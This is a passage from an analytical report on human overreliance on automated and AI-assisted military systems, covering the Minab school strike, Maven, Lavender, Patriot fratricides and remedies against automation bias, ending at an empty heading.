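The analyst's note recorded a change at this site, while the warnings only marked the intelligence as old. If most Iranian targets carried the same warning, it would not have singled out the school, and staff may have learned to click past it, as people ignore an alarm that is usually false. Still, a general warning is a good reason to recheck every building on the list. It is unclear whether the warnings appeared in Maven. If they appeared only in the older databases, a person approving targets in Maven may never have seen them.

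Several later checks could have caught the mistake. One was target vetting, an optional step that tests the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Albergotti's sources say human reviewers would also have looked over the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike. Recent satellite images showed walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer would have had to check older images to know that these were new.

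### The dispute over AI's part

Early accounts blamed people and old data. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed a New York Times report that the inquiry would probably blame outdated targeting information. Orenstein's *When Intelligence Fails* (2026) traced the preliminary finding to target coding at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which runs both databases. It also reported that officials thought AI was an unlikely cause. Albergotti argued that AI would probably have avoided the error, because software can search far more material than a person can and the school appeared in public sources, including a list of Iranian businesses.

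In September Bloomberg published a different account, citing people involved in the internal review. According to EconoTimes's summary, the military's records still labelled the school an IRGC facility, and Maven included it among the sites it recommended for attack on the first day. The sources said that some staff at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts and decisions about the team's role. RT's *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary by the Russian state broadcaster, adds that officials said there had been too little time to finalise the targets.

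The two accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. People failed to correct the record, Maven turned it into a recommendation, and some staff then trusted the recommendation too much. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Even if he is right, automation bias could have led that person to decide without checking anything.

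Albergotti's argument that AI would have found the school depends on what data the AI searches. A program that compared the target list with current maps would probably have flagged the building. Bloomberg reports that Maven instead ranked entries from the old database, a method that would have repeated the error faster.

Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Some targeting experts want software to check targets against services such as Google Maps and flag anomalies for a person. Such a check could well have saved the school because it draws on evidence from outside the military's database. But staff could make a new kind of omission error if they come to treat the absence of a flag as proof that a building is military. Public maps are incomplete in many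 war zones, and an enemy could list a barracks as a clinic. The check will help most if staff still have to look at a recent image when the software finds nothing wrong.

### A Chinese ship and a list of names

An AI-assisted mistake can also enter the process before anyone proposes a target. In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report circulated across the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed in September that the report was false. An analyst who prepared it with AI had misidentified the cargo, and American forces nearly boarded the ship, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The story relies on four anonymous sources.

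It is unclear whether the AI suggested the wrong identification or the analyst made it and used AI for something else. Only the first would be a commission error by the analyst. Either way, the operation's planners received a finished report, and they could not allow for an AI's mistakes unless the report explained what the AI had done. They did have a better chance to correct a mistake than the staff who approved the Minab strike, because preparing to board a ship takes time and a commander can call it off until the boarding party arrives.

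The Israeli program Lavender raises the question of how much checking counts as approval. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about the program, which rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The officers also said that the army approved Lavender's wide use after checking a sample of its results and finding about 90 per cent of them correct.

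The Israeli military denied this account. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently. The two accounts are partly compatible, because an officer could spend only 20 seconds on an examination that the rules required to be independent. Outsiders would need to know how long the examinations took and what they covered to settle the matter.

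If the officers are right, the check was poorly suited to catching the likely errors. Confirming that a target is male would catch a woman using a militant's phone, but not a civilian man with the same name as a militant. A 10 per cent error rate across 37,000 names would mean 3,700 people wrongly marked, and this check would miss most of the men among them. Officers who applied the same check more carefully would not have caught many more errors.

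### Deference or command policy

These cases support two explanations of why people approve bad targets. One is that staff could have checked the targets but deferred to the software. The other is that commanders accepted a rate of error and set a pace that left staff no time to check.

The best argument that staff at Minab deferred to the software is that checking the target would have been easy. The school was in public listings, and a search would have taken minutes, a small effort with more than 150 lives at stake. Any staff who had time to search but did not were showing the weak form of automation bias, like the students who did not glance at a gauge. If Maven cut the work on a target list from hours to minutes, staff could have spent the time saved checking the targets. Bloomberg's sources say some staff trusted Maven too much. Jack Shanahan, the founding director of Project Maven,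 told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Supporters of the other explanation would point to whoever decided how to spend those hours. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that operators have very little time to review them. Commanders reportedly ignored the warnings, and other decisions left out the civilian-harm team. Звезда's *CNN* (2026), another Russian summary of CNN's July report, adds that intelligence analysts were overloaded. A reviewer who distrusted Maven would have had the same workload and lacked the same specialists.

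Mistaken strikes also happened before anyone blamed targeting software. Crootof (2026) lists a 2015 American attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 American attack that killed ten civilians. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this kind of error if it copies existing practice. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would protect civilians and so do not get them. A commander's priorities can therefore shape the software before an operator uses it.

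The timing of the Minab strike complicates the argument about pace. The strike hit a fixed target that had been in the records for years, on the first day of a war that the United States helped to start. Albergotti's sources believe the site was on a list that Central Command had compiled over decades. Nobody had to find it and approve it within minutes, as a missile crew might. If reviewers ran out of time, it was because their superiors had chosen the date, the number of targets and the size of the staff, not because the enemy had forced them to hurry.

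Some legal commentators reject a sharp division between the two explanations. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Opinio Juris, 2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures by changing the conditions in which people exercise judgement. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog) similarly warns against separating human error from the systems that shape decisions. The causes do interact, since time pressure makes people check less, but they need different remedies. Training might help a reviewer who has time and does not use it, while a reviewer with two minutes per target needs a shorter list or more colleagues.

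On the present evidence, command policy explains more of what happened at Minab than excessive trust in the software does. Specific failures, namely the unlinked databases, the ignored warnings and the absent specialists, weakened the process before any operator had to judge a recommendation. The evidence of excessive trust comes from unnamed sources who described some staff in general terms and may have an interest in blaming junior colleagues or a machine. This judgement could change if the Pentagon released its records.

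| Record | Would suggest deference | Would suggest command policy |
|---|---|---|
| Screen logs | Recent images or warnings were available, and reviewers did not open them | Reviewers had no access to them, or reported a problem that a superior dismissed |
| Review times | Reviewers finished early | Reviewers used all the time they had, and it was too short |
| Approval rates | Staff approved Maven's proposals more readily than equally sound ones from human planners | Staff approved both at the same high rate |
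| Orders and schedules | Orders required a fresh check, and staff with time for it skipped it | Orders waived the check, set a quota or accepted a known error rate |
| Objections | Staff were free to remove targets but seldom did | Staff raised doubts, and commanders kept the targets |

The comparison of approval rates is the most useful, because it resembles experiments in which people receive the same advice from a machine and from a colleague. Shereshevsky and his colleagues ran such a test on serving Israeli personnel and found no automation bias, which counts somewhat against deference as an explanation for the approval of Lavender's recommendations. However, their participants were not working through a list of thousands of names in wartime.

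The records may also differ between people. A commander could have waived a check knowing that the data was old, while an operator further down assumed that Maven had already done the check. The commander would have taken a deliberate risk, and only the operator would have shown automation bias.

### Maven in Somalia

Minab is a single strike, so it cannot show whether Maven makes civilian deaths more or less common. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examines one of Maven's first deployments. US forces introduced Maven's image-recognition software at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi finds that civilian harm increased after Maven arrived, and finds no evidence that Maven reduced it.

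The finding helps answer claims that such software has already made strikes safer. If Maven had greatly reduced the danger to civilians and nothing else had changed, civilian deaths should have fallen. The Brennan Center, an American policy institute, also points out that many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested.

But other things did change. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened the rules for strikes. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had remained as dangerous to civilians as before, that increase would have raised civilian deaths by 80 per cent. Counting deaths per strike would remove this effect, but not the effect of looser rules, which could have made each strike more dangerous with or without Maven.

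Maven's effect is also hard to measure because the number of strikes that used it is classified. If Maven doubled the danger to civilians in a quarter of strikes and had no effect on the rest, average harm per strike would rise by only 25 per cent. When there are few strikes, chance could easily hide a change of that size, whether harm rose or fell. The comparison therefore shows that civilian harm did not visibly fall after Maven arrived, but it does not show that Maven caused the rise.

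Shabibi also draws on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* to describe a strike in which Maven's role is clearer. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim, and the Pentagon never released the results of a second review.

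Maven probably contributed to the attack, because without its detection the commander might not have known the vehicle was there. But Maven correctly identified the object as a vehicle. If Barakat's account is true, the mistake was treating the people inside as a threat, and a more accurate detector would not have prevented it.

To estimate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without it in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. Iraq and Syria could not serve as the comparison group, because Maven arrived there in the same month as in Somalia. Even with a declassified list of the strikes that used Maven, researchers would need to account for where commanders used it. Those strikes would look more dangerous than the others if they were mainly in crowded towns, and safer if they were mainly on isolated camps.

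## How combat differs from civil flight

Combat can affect the mistakes people make with automation in two ways. It can change how they think, for example when a crew learns never to question its screen. It can also change the situations they face, so that the same habits cause more mistakes or worse ones. Training may correct how a crew thinks, but it cannot change the situations the crew faces, such as how rarely enemy missiles appear.

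### Rare missiles among friendly aircraft

In the first 30 days of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units faced nine missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, according to the Defense Science Board. Suppose a classifier catches nearly all the missiles and mislabels only 0.1 per cent of the sorties as missiles. It would produce about 41 false alarms and nine correct ones, so only about 18 per cent of its missile labels would be right. A crew that fired at every missile label because the classifier is "99.9 per cent accurate" would be firing at friendly aircraft about four times out of five.

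The real crews did much better. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units, nine against missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The two wrong engagements amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. Either the system mislabelled far fewer aircraft than in the illustration, or crews rejected most of its false labels.

The ratio also depends on which missiles are counted. The Board counted the nine that threatened areas Patriot was defending, but *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003) cites an Army report documenting 23 Iraqi launches. If the illustration used 23 real missiles, a missile label would be right 36 per cent of the time.

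Sorties are also not independent trials. Many flights never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several, and each radar observed them repeatedly. The Board put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by the 60 deployed batteries in the millions. If there were two million, an error rate of 0.1 per cent per observation would produce 2,000 false labels, compared with 41 if each sortie counted as one observation.

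Errors also come in groups, because an aircraft with a dead transponder may look suspicious to every battery it passes. Grouping makes the monthly number of errors much less predictable without changing the average. If false labels arise independently and average 41 a month, the total will usually fall between about 28 and 54. If they come in bursts of ten, a month could plausibly have 10 or 80, and a crew may see none for weeks and then several in an hour.

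Low base rates also occur in civil flight, where real engine fires are rare, but in war the base rate can change within minutes. Suppose an enemy fires 50 missiles in an hour when 100 friendly aircraft are flying. The same classifier would produce about 50 true labels and, on average, 0.1 false ones. A crew that stopped to question each label would let missiles through. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but accepts that a raid on this scale requires a high level of automation. The level of trust in the labels that suits such a raid would be far too high on an ordinary day.

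The Army has since tried to match Patriot's firing mode to the threat. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. This rule saves time when crews have the least time to respond, but it depends on Patriot identifying the target correctly. In 2003, Patriot misidentified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so the new rule would still have allowed automatic fire at both.

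Rare threats also affect operators' attention. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army study that Hawley led, described the operator's job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Civil research on vigilance is consistent with his complaint.

### When firing is worthwhile

Let *q* be the chance that a target is hostile, *W* the cost of a wrong shot and *M* the cost of a missed attack. Firing carries an expected loss of (1 − *q*) × *W*, because it does harm only if the target is friendly. Holding fire carries an expected loss of *q* × *M*. Firing is therefore worthwhile when *q* × *M* is greater than (1 − *q*) × *W*, or

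*q* / (1 − *q*) > *W* / *M*.

The left side is the odds that the target is hostile. In the illustration, a missile label alone gives odds of 9 to 41, or 0.22. Suppose a wrong shot would kill the two people aboard the target. If letting a real missile through would kill six people, the threshold is 2/6, or 0.33, and the crew should hold fire. If it would kill 37, the threshold falls to 0.05 and the crew should fire, even though the label is wrong about four times out of five.

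ABC News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (2026) reports that an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba, Kuwait, on 1 March 2026. Because the drone evaded the defences, the case shows the harm a missed attack can cause, but not the harm that can follow a decision to hold fire.

The other case is the frigate USS Stark, which an Iraqi aircraft hit with two missiles in the Persian Gulf in 1987. The ship never fired in its own defence. A Navy investigation found that its combat system could have defended it if the crew had used the system properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy Panel Stresses Safety After Stark Attack*. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report*, intelligence staff had briefed the crew on the danger of a deliberate attack, but Iraq was "practically an ally". The crew's estimate of *q* was probably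 too low.

The Los Angeles Times' *Attack on Stark Ends 2 Careers* reports that the Navy reprimanded the Stark's captain and weapons officer, and that both left the service. Captains in the Gulf the following year would have known that holding fire could get people killed and end their own careers. Such penalties can shift a captain's threshold for firing away from the one that would save the most people.

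The threshold for firing can also rise steeply. If the target might be an airliner carrying 290 people, and holding fire against a real attacker would kill 37 sailors, the captain needs odds of about 8 to 1, or 89 per cent certainty, that the target is hostile.

In civil flight the cautious choice is usually the safe one. A pilot can abandon a landing and try again. Airport security is more like air defence, because staff look for a few attackers among many passengers. CREATE (2022), a research centre at the University of Southern California, argued that airport security officials make implicit assumptions about the acceptable trade-off, which may neither maximise safety nor satisfy everyone affected. But a false alarm at an airport usually leads only to a search of the passenger, and staff can correct the mistake.

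The firing rule applies at the last moment when a crew can decide. Before then, waiting for more evidence may be better than deciding either way. Larry Lewis, whose work Brookings describes, recommends "tactical patience", in which a force risks a machine instead of a person by sending it closer to identify a target. If a missed attack would destroy only an empty vehicle, *M* is small and a crew can demand stronger evidence before firing. This does not help a Patriot battery protecting a city, since the people below are still at risk.

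### Why a wrong shot does not prove bias

Even a crew that follows the rule perfectly will sometimes shoot down a friendly aircraft. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains that the theory separates two reasons for such errors. One is how well the evidence distinguishes friend from enemy, called *d′*, and the other is the criterion, or how strong the evidence must be before a person acts.

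*Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a psychology article, gives the best criterion when the two errors cost the same. It also shows that the criterion should change after a cue from an automated aid. Adding unequal costs gives

criterion = ln[(odds against a missile) × (*W* / *M*)] / *d′*.

An observer with a positive criterion demands stronger evidence than a neutral observer would, and one with a negative criterion accepts weaker evidence. Suppose a crew has its own evidence about the 50 labelled targets, separate from the classifier's, with a *d′* of 2. The odds against any one of these targets being a missile are 41 to 9.

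| Cost of a missed attack, compared with a wrong shot | Best criterion | Missiles fired at, of 9 | Friendly aircraft fired at, of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | +0.76 | about 5 | about 2 |
| 3 times as high | +0.21 | about 7 | about 5 |
| 10 times as high | −0.39 | about 8 | about 11 |

The crew is equally skilled and unbiased in every row, but it fires at five times as many friends in the last row as in the first. An investigator who saw only the 11 wrong shots could easily mistake the effect of high stakes for excessive trust in the classifier.

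Evidence of bias has to come from how the crew made its decision. Brookings cites a 2019 Center for Naval Analyses report, which found that the operator in the F/A-18 case approved Patriot's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him". This finding is better evidence of bias than the pilot's death, provided the information would have cast doubt on how Patriot had classified the aircraft. However, the finding is hard to reconcile with Hawley's account, in which the director had meant only to ready the launchers.

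On 4 December 2026 another American aircraft brought down a US F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz. The pilot ejected safely. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that the incident followed several Iranian drone and missile threats. Recent attacks make it more likely that the next unidentified object is hostile, so a low threshold for treating it as hostile may have been reasonable. Nobody outside the investigation can yet tell whether the threshold was too low, the evidence was poor or someone trusted a faulty display.

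### Failures that an enemy chooses

Most faults in civil aircraft come from wear, weather or design mistakes, and their timing does not depend on how ready the crew is. An enemy can cause failures deliberately and concentrate them when the crew is least ready, for example by attacking at shift change, jamming several sensors together or sending decoys ahead of real missiles.

In combat, it is not enough for a crew's trust to match a system's average error rate, because errors can be far more frequent when an enemy is deceiving the system. Suppose a system mislabels 1 per cent of tracks on average, but 30 per cent during the one hour in a hundred when it is being deceived. Its error rate in the other 99 hours will be about 0.7 per cent. A crew that relied on the average would expect one error in a hundred tracks during the attack and get 30.

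The type of interference affects which mistake people make. Jamming is often obvious because the screen fills with noise or the link drops, and the crew must then recover. Deception can leave the display looking normal. It might hide a real missile and cause an omission error, or make a friendly aircraft look hostile and cause a commission error. An enemy could also trigger false alarms until the crew switched off a system that was still better than their own judgement.

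Frequent enemy interference might keep a military crew more alert than a civil pilot. In the 1993 flight simulation, people caught far more failures when the automation's reliability kept changing than when it stayed constant. But reliability in that experiment changed every ten minutes, and an enemy may leave a system alone for months to surprise its operators once.

The argument that deception is a major difference between combat and civil flight rests more on reasoning than on experiments. Arthur Holland Michel, whom Brookings quotes, argued that battlefields are "harsh, dynamic and adversarial" and vary more than the data used to build and verify autonomous systems. His claim is about machines, and how people respond when an enemy causes a machine to mislead them needs separate testing. Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shows what a false signal can do, but not how crews respond to an enemy's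 deception. The difference is also not absolute, because airliners near war zones now encounter false satellite-navigation signals.

Sources also disagree about where combat is most confusing. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues that autonomous weapons may work in the "low-clutter" sky or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat. But Hawley describes Patriot's airspace as cluttered and ambiguous, and the Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet over the sea. Ramos is probably right that a street is harder to interpret than the sky, but an easier background does not help much if the identification signals fail.

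### Reliability in exercises and in war

Airliners make similar flights every day, so the autopilot's behaviour last month is a fair guide for the pilot to its behaviour this month. A missile crew learns about its system mostly from tests and exercises. The crew will trust the system too much if these are easier than war, and may trust it too little if the organisers insert more faults than would occur in war.

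In 2003, however, the exercises had been a good guide because they had already exposed the poor identification equipment. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it thoroughly. Hawley's 2007 report adds that operational tests had also shown Patriot misclassifying targets. Developers did not fully correct the problem in software upgrades, and information about it did not reach operator training or tactical procedures. Crews therefore trusted the system too much partly because nobody had passed on what the Army already knew.

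Exercises can overstate the reliability of both the crew and the machine if everyone knows the script. In 2017 Hawley wrote that tests of Patriot software upgrades continued to produce incidents like those of 2003, particularly when events departed from the plan and operators met situations they had not trained for. This evidence concerns one American system and comes largely from one researcher who had worked on it for decades, so it is uncertain how far exercises overstate reliability in other forces.

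### Finding out whether a shot was right

A pilot who shuts down an engine after a fire warning usually learns soon after landing whether there was a fire, because mechanics inspect the engine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded in 2009 that people develop reliable intuition only in regular environments whose patterns they can learn through practice and feedback. Combat often lacks both this regularity and the opportunity to learn from practice and feedback.

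Troops learn of a mistaken attack most quickly when the victims are on the same radio network. In Afghanistan in 2009, Ramos authorised his platoon to fire after radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all pointed to the enemy. He then learned from a panicked radio call that the platoon had engaged the wrong location and wounded two of his fellow Rangers. By contrast, the crew that shot down the F/A-18 may not have known at first what it had hit, and staff who approve a strike on a distant building may never learn who was inside.

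There are also too few real engagements to learn much about reliability. If a different battery made each of the 11 American engagements in 2003, about 29 of the roughly 40 American batteries never fired. The Board rated eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success. Even nine clear successes in nine attempts would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate as high as 28 per cent.

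Scarce feedback should make people's trust in a system less accurate, but that trust could become either too high or too low. Someone who never learns of the system's mistakes will probably trust it more, as did the participants in Foroughi and colleagues' experiment who overlooked a missed target. Someone who hears only about the disasters may trust it too little. Because feedback changes how people judge the next alarm, this difference between combat and civil flight affects thinking as well as record-keeping.

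### Secret reports and shared ones

Civil crews can learn from failures they have never experienced. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from American pilots, air-traffic controllers and others. It removes identifying details and makes the reports available to researchers. A pilot at one airline can read about a misleading display that nearly caused an accident at another.

Armed forces have internal reporting schemes, but they share much less with outsiders than civil aviation does. The Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified, as are the Army inquiry reports that Hawley drew on. Nine months after the Port Shuaiba attack, the Army had not published its findings. The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian drone evaded US detection systems in deadly attack in Kuwait* reports that technical details of how the drone got past the defences will remain secret.

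There is a good reason for the secrecy, because an explanation could help Iran repeat the attack. Confidentiality can also encourage witnesses to admit mistakes. Neither reason justifies keeping a known fault from the crews who have to work with it, and the classification tests before 2003 show that the Army could fail to tell its own operators about one. Secrecy probably has little effect on an operator's thinking in the moment, but it lets the same error recur in another unit.

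Public accounts of combat losses also appear slowly or conflict. The military first publicly explained the loss of the F-16 two days later, in a Central Command statement (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Toropin attributes the loss of three F-15Es in March to Kuwaiti air defences, whereas other accounts blamed a fighter pilot. Researchers cannot compare human error in ground batteries and fighters if they do not know which one fired.

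### Rank and the power to object

Rank could make errors more or less likely. A junior operator who doubts a label may have to contradict a superior during an attack. But a commander can order someone to check every label and give that person the authority to stop a launch.

Airlines have hierarchies too, so in this respect a cockpit differs from a warship only in degree. At Tenerife in 1977, a KLM captain began his take-off without clearance and dismissed his flight engineer's question about whether another jet was still on the runway. The jets collided, killing 583 people, and airlines later taught junior crew members to challenge captains.

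A junior operator who notices an error must still report it and persuade the commander. Suppose the operator notices 60 per cent of wrong labels, speaks up about half of those, and persuades the commander two times out of three. These challenges will stop 20 per cent of the errors. Improving the operator's detection rate to 90 per cent would raise this to 30 per cent, while having the operator report every doubt would raise it to 40 per cent.

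The military evidence comes mainly from investigations and interviews, which cannot separate the effects of rank from those of workload or poor information. Investigators criticised the Gettysburg's crew for not speaking up firmly. At Port Shuaiba, officers told the Associated Press that the Pentagon had ignored concerns about the port's weak defences against drones. The Army inquiry recommended no disciplinary action, and the officers' allegations do not establish that rank caused the decision. If the allegations are accurate, though, superiors did not act on warnings they received, and teaching juniors to speak up would not have solved that problem.

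Military superiors can also order personnel to trust a machine. Kahn and colleagues point out that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. An operator who follows such a procedure need not be biased, because the people who wrote it made the mistake. Kahn and colleagues suggest testing this in laboratory experiments with teams. One version would give every team the same wrong label and vary only whether the commander had ordered them to trust the system, ordered them to check it or said nothing.

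### Changes in thinking and changes in conditions

| Difference | How it could change people's thinking | How it could change the number or cost of errors |
|---|---|---|
| Rare threats | Quiet watches weaken attention | Most alarms may be false, until a large raid begins |
| High cost of a missed attack | Fear of blame may shift the threshold | Firing on weaker evidence becomes reasonable, so more friends die |
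| Deception and jamming | Trust may collapse, or alertness may rise | Failures come together during an attack |
| Exercises unlike war | Crews learn the wrong level of trust | The system meets conditions that nobody tested |
| Scarce feedback | Trust drifts away from actual reliability | Mistakes go uncorrected |
| Secrecy | Crews may never hear of a known weakness | The same fault recurs elsewhere |
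| Rank | People may defer, or check because they must | Errors that someone noticed still get through |

The calculations based on base rates and the consequences of error are the most certain part of this comparison, because they hold for any crew. Deception, feedback and rank plausibly affect how people think, but there is much less direct evidence for these effects. An experiment could separate the two kinds of effect by giving airline pilots and missile crews the same task, with the same false labels, base rate and penalties. Any remaining difference between the groups would come from the people, their training or their selection. Changing the base rate for both groups would then show how much their performance depends on the setting.

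### Can selection and drill make up for it?

Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that armed forces are unusually well placed to manage these risks, and could surpass the commercial sector, because they control their users through testing, policy and rigorous training. Kahn's example is the F/A-18, whose pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer controls the aircraft more reliably. The West Point cadets' resistance to wrong advice gives the argument some experimental support.

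The catapult rule shows that drill can make people rely on a machine when they should. Drill helps less when the right response varies. A catapult launch is almost the same every time, but a Patriot crew has to trust a label during a missile raid and question an identical one during a quiet period. According to Hawley's 2007 report, the Army board that investigated the 2003 shootdowns criticised "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal to be placed in the hands of crews" with such limited training.

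Rigorous selection does not rule out these errors either. Ramos was leading Rangers, an elite force, when all his sources misled him. In 1994, American F-15 pilots mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down, killing 26 people. The Royal Australian Air Force's *Shoot, Don't Shoot* (2021), a book linked to a training programme on high-consequence decisions, is dedicated to them. These cases do not show how many more errors less selected people would have made.

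In the signal-detection calculation, if a missed attack is three times as bad as a wrong shot, the crew in the earlier table fires at about seven of the nine missiles and five of the 41 friends. Training that made the crew better at telling the two apart, raising its *d′* from 2 to 3, would improve this to about eight missiles and two friends. Such training can therefore offset some of the effect of a low base rate, provided the crew has informative evidence to judge.

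Kahn and Hawley may both be right, because Kahn describes what armed forces could achieve and Hawley describes what the U.S. Army did. In 2017 Hawley reported that the Army had added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training and taught crews how to question a classification. But it had not substantially lengthened the training, and routine personnel practices still moved operators to other jobs before they became fully proficient.

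## Training, design and rules against overreliance

The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to Patriot training on the assumption that people who have seen a machine fail will check it more carefully. Experiments give this idea some support, and researchers have tested several other remedies. Most of the remedies change one term in the rule that checking is worthwhile when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*. Practice with failures corrects an operator's estimate of *p*, the chance that the advice is wrong. Accountability makes the operator feel more of the loss, *L*. Better displays make a check more likely to expose an error (*d*) or less laborious (*c*). Any of these could also make people refuse good advice, so a fair test has to count good advice refused as well as bad advice accepted.

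### Practising with a machine that fails

Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested this kind of practice in 2008. Their 24 participants, all engineering students, ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed its faults. Half encountered wrong diagnoses during training, while the researchers only warned the other half that the aid could be wrong. Students who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis, though still not all of them. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the students who followed it tended to be those who had checked least.

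With only 12 students in each group, the experiment could detect a change in checking but was unlikely to detect a change in errors. Even if practice had cut the number who followed the wrong diagnosis from four to one, the difference could easily have been due to chance. A related experiment from the same laboratory suggested that practice helps only with the kind of failure people have practised. Students who had seen the aid miss faults watched for missed faults but did not get better at questioning wrong diagnoses. A missile crew would therefore need practice both with false tracks and with missiles that never appear on the screen.

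Explaining the problem seems to work less well than experiencing it. Explaining the two kinds of error to Skitka's students reduced their commission errors. But when Mosier and colleagues tested professional airline crews in 2001, neither explicit training about automation bias nor prompts to verify the automation had any effect. This is the best evidence that lectures, the easiest training for an armed force to provide, are not enough.

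The effect of practice may also fade during a watch when little happens. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. In a later study, short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people keep searching properly once targets became rare again. Many airports use a similar method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted the weapons.

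A targeting cell could copy this by adding a few known civilian sites to each list and removing them before anyone plans a strike. If one target in a hundred were planted, review would take about 1 per cent longer. Planting false tracks in a live missile battery would be far more dangerous, because the crew might fire at one or dismiss a real missile as a drill. Replaying recorded tracks on a separate console during quiet hours would avoid both risks, though operators would know they were being tested.

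### Answering for accuracy

In a 2000 study, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance in an interview after simulated flights. Students who expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their responses made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Making students answer for other parts of the job, such as keeping a symbol on its target, did not reduce these errors.

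In the 1998 experiment with airline pilots, by contrast, the accountability that the researchers imposed made no difference. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Professional pilots, like battery commanders, answer for their decisions every day, so the promise of one more interview may have added little.

In armed forces, what people are held accountable for probably matters more than whether they are held accountable at all. A targeting officer whose superiors ask only how many targets the cell approved has a reason to skip checks. The Navy's treatment of the Stark's captain gave others a reason to fire early. Superiors could instead ask whether operators consulted the evidence they could in the time available. This would avoid punishing reasonable decisions that turned out badly. It would require a review afterwards,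 and would work only if the system had recorded what the operator saw.

### Adding a second person

Working with a colleague, the most familiar safeguard, did not significantly help the students Skitka tested. In the 2001 experiment, professional crews showed the same bias as pilots flying alone.

A second reviewer also adds 500 staff hours for every 1,000 targets if each review takes half an hour. A commander would probably get more from those hours if the second reviewer looked for separate evidence, but the experiments with pairs did not test this.

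### Judging before seeing the advice

People who form an opinion before they see the machine's answer have something to compare it with. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 online participants, who used a simulated AI to help them replace an ingredient in a meal. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice and some had to click to see it. Together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with showing the advice and an explanation immediately, but did not eliminate it, and participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped them most.

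A 2022 study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues shows the drawback of having people answer before they see an AI's advice. The researchers asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool, either from the start or after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. They also took no longer, which the researchers had not expected.

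Judging first is therefore most useful where people are about as accurate as the machine and make different mistakes. It suits the review of fixed targets, where a reviewer could describe a building from a recent image before learning what the database calls it. At Minab, that reviewer would have had to explain the separate entrance without the word "naval" in mind. In air defence, the label often arrives with the track, and hiding it for ten seconds would use half the time available in the earlier example of a missile flying towards a friendly jet. The West Point and nine-country experiments do not help measure the benefit of judging first, because everyone who received advice in them had already answered.

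### Showing confidence and reasons

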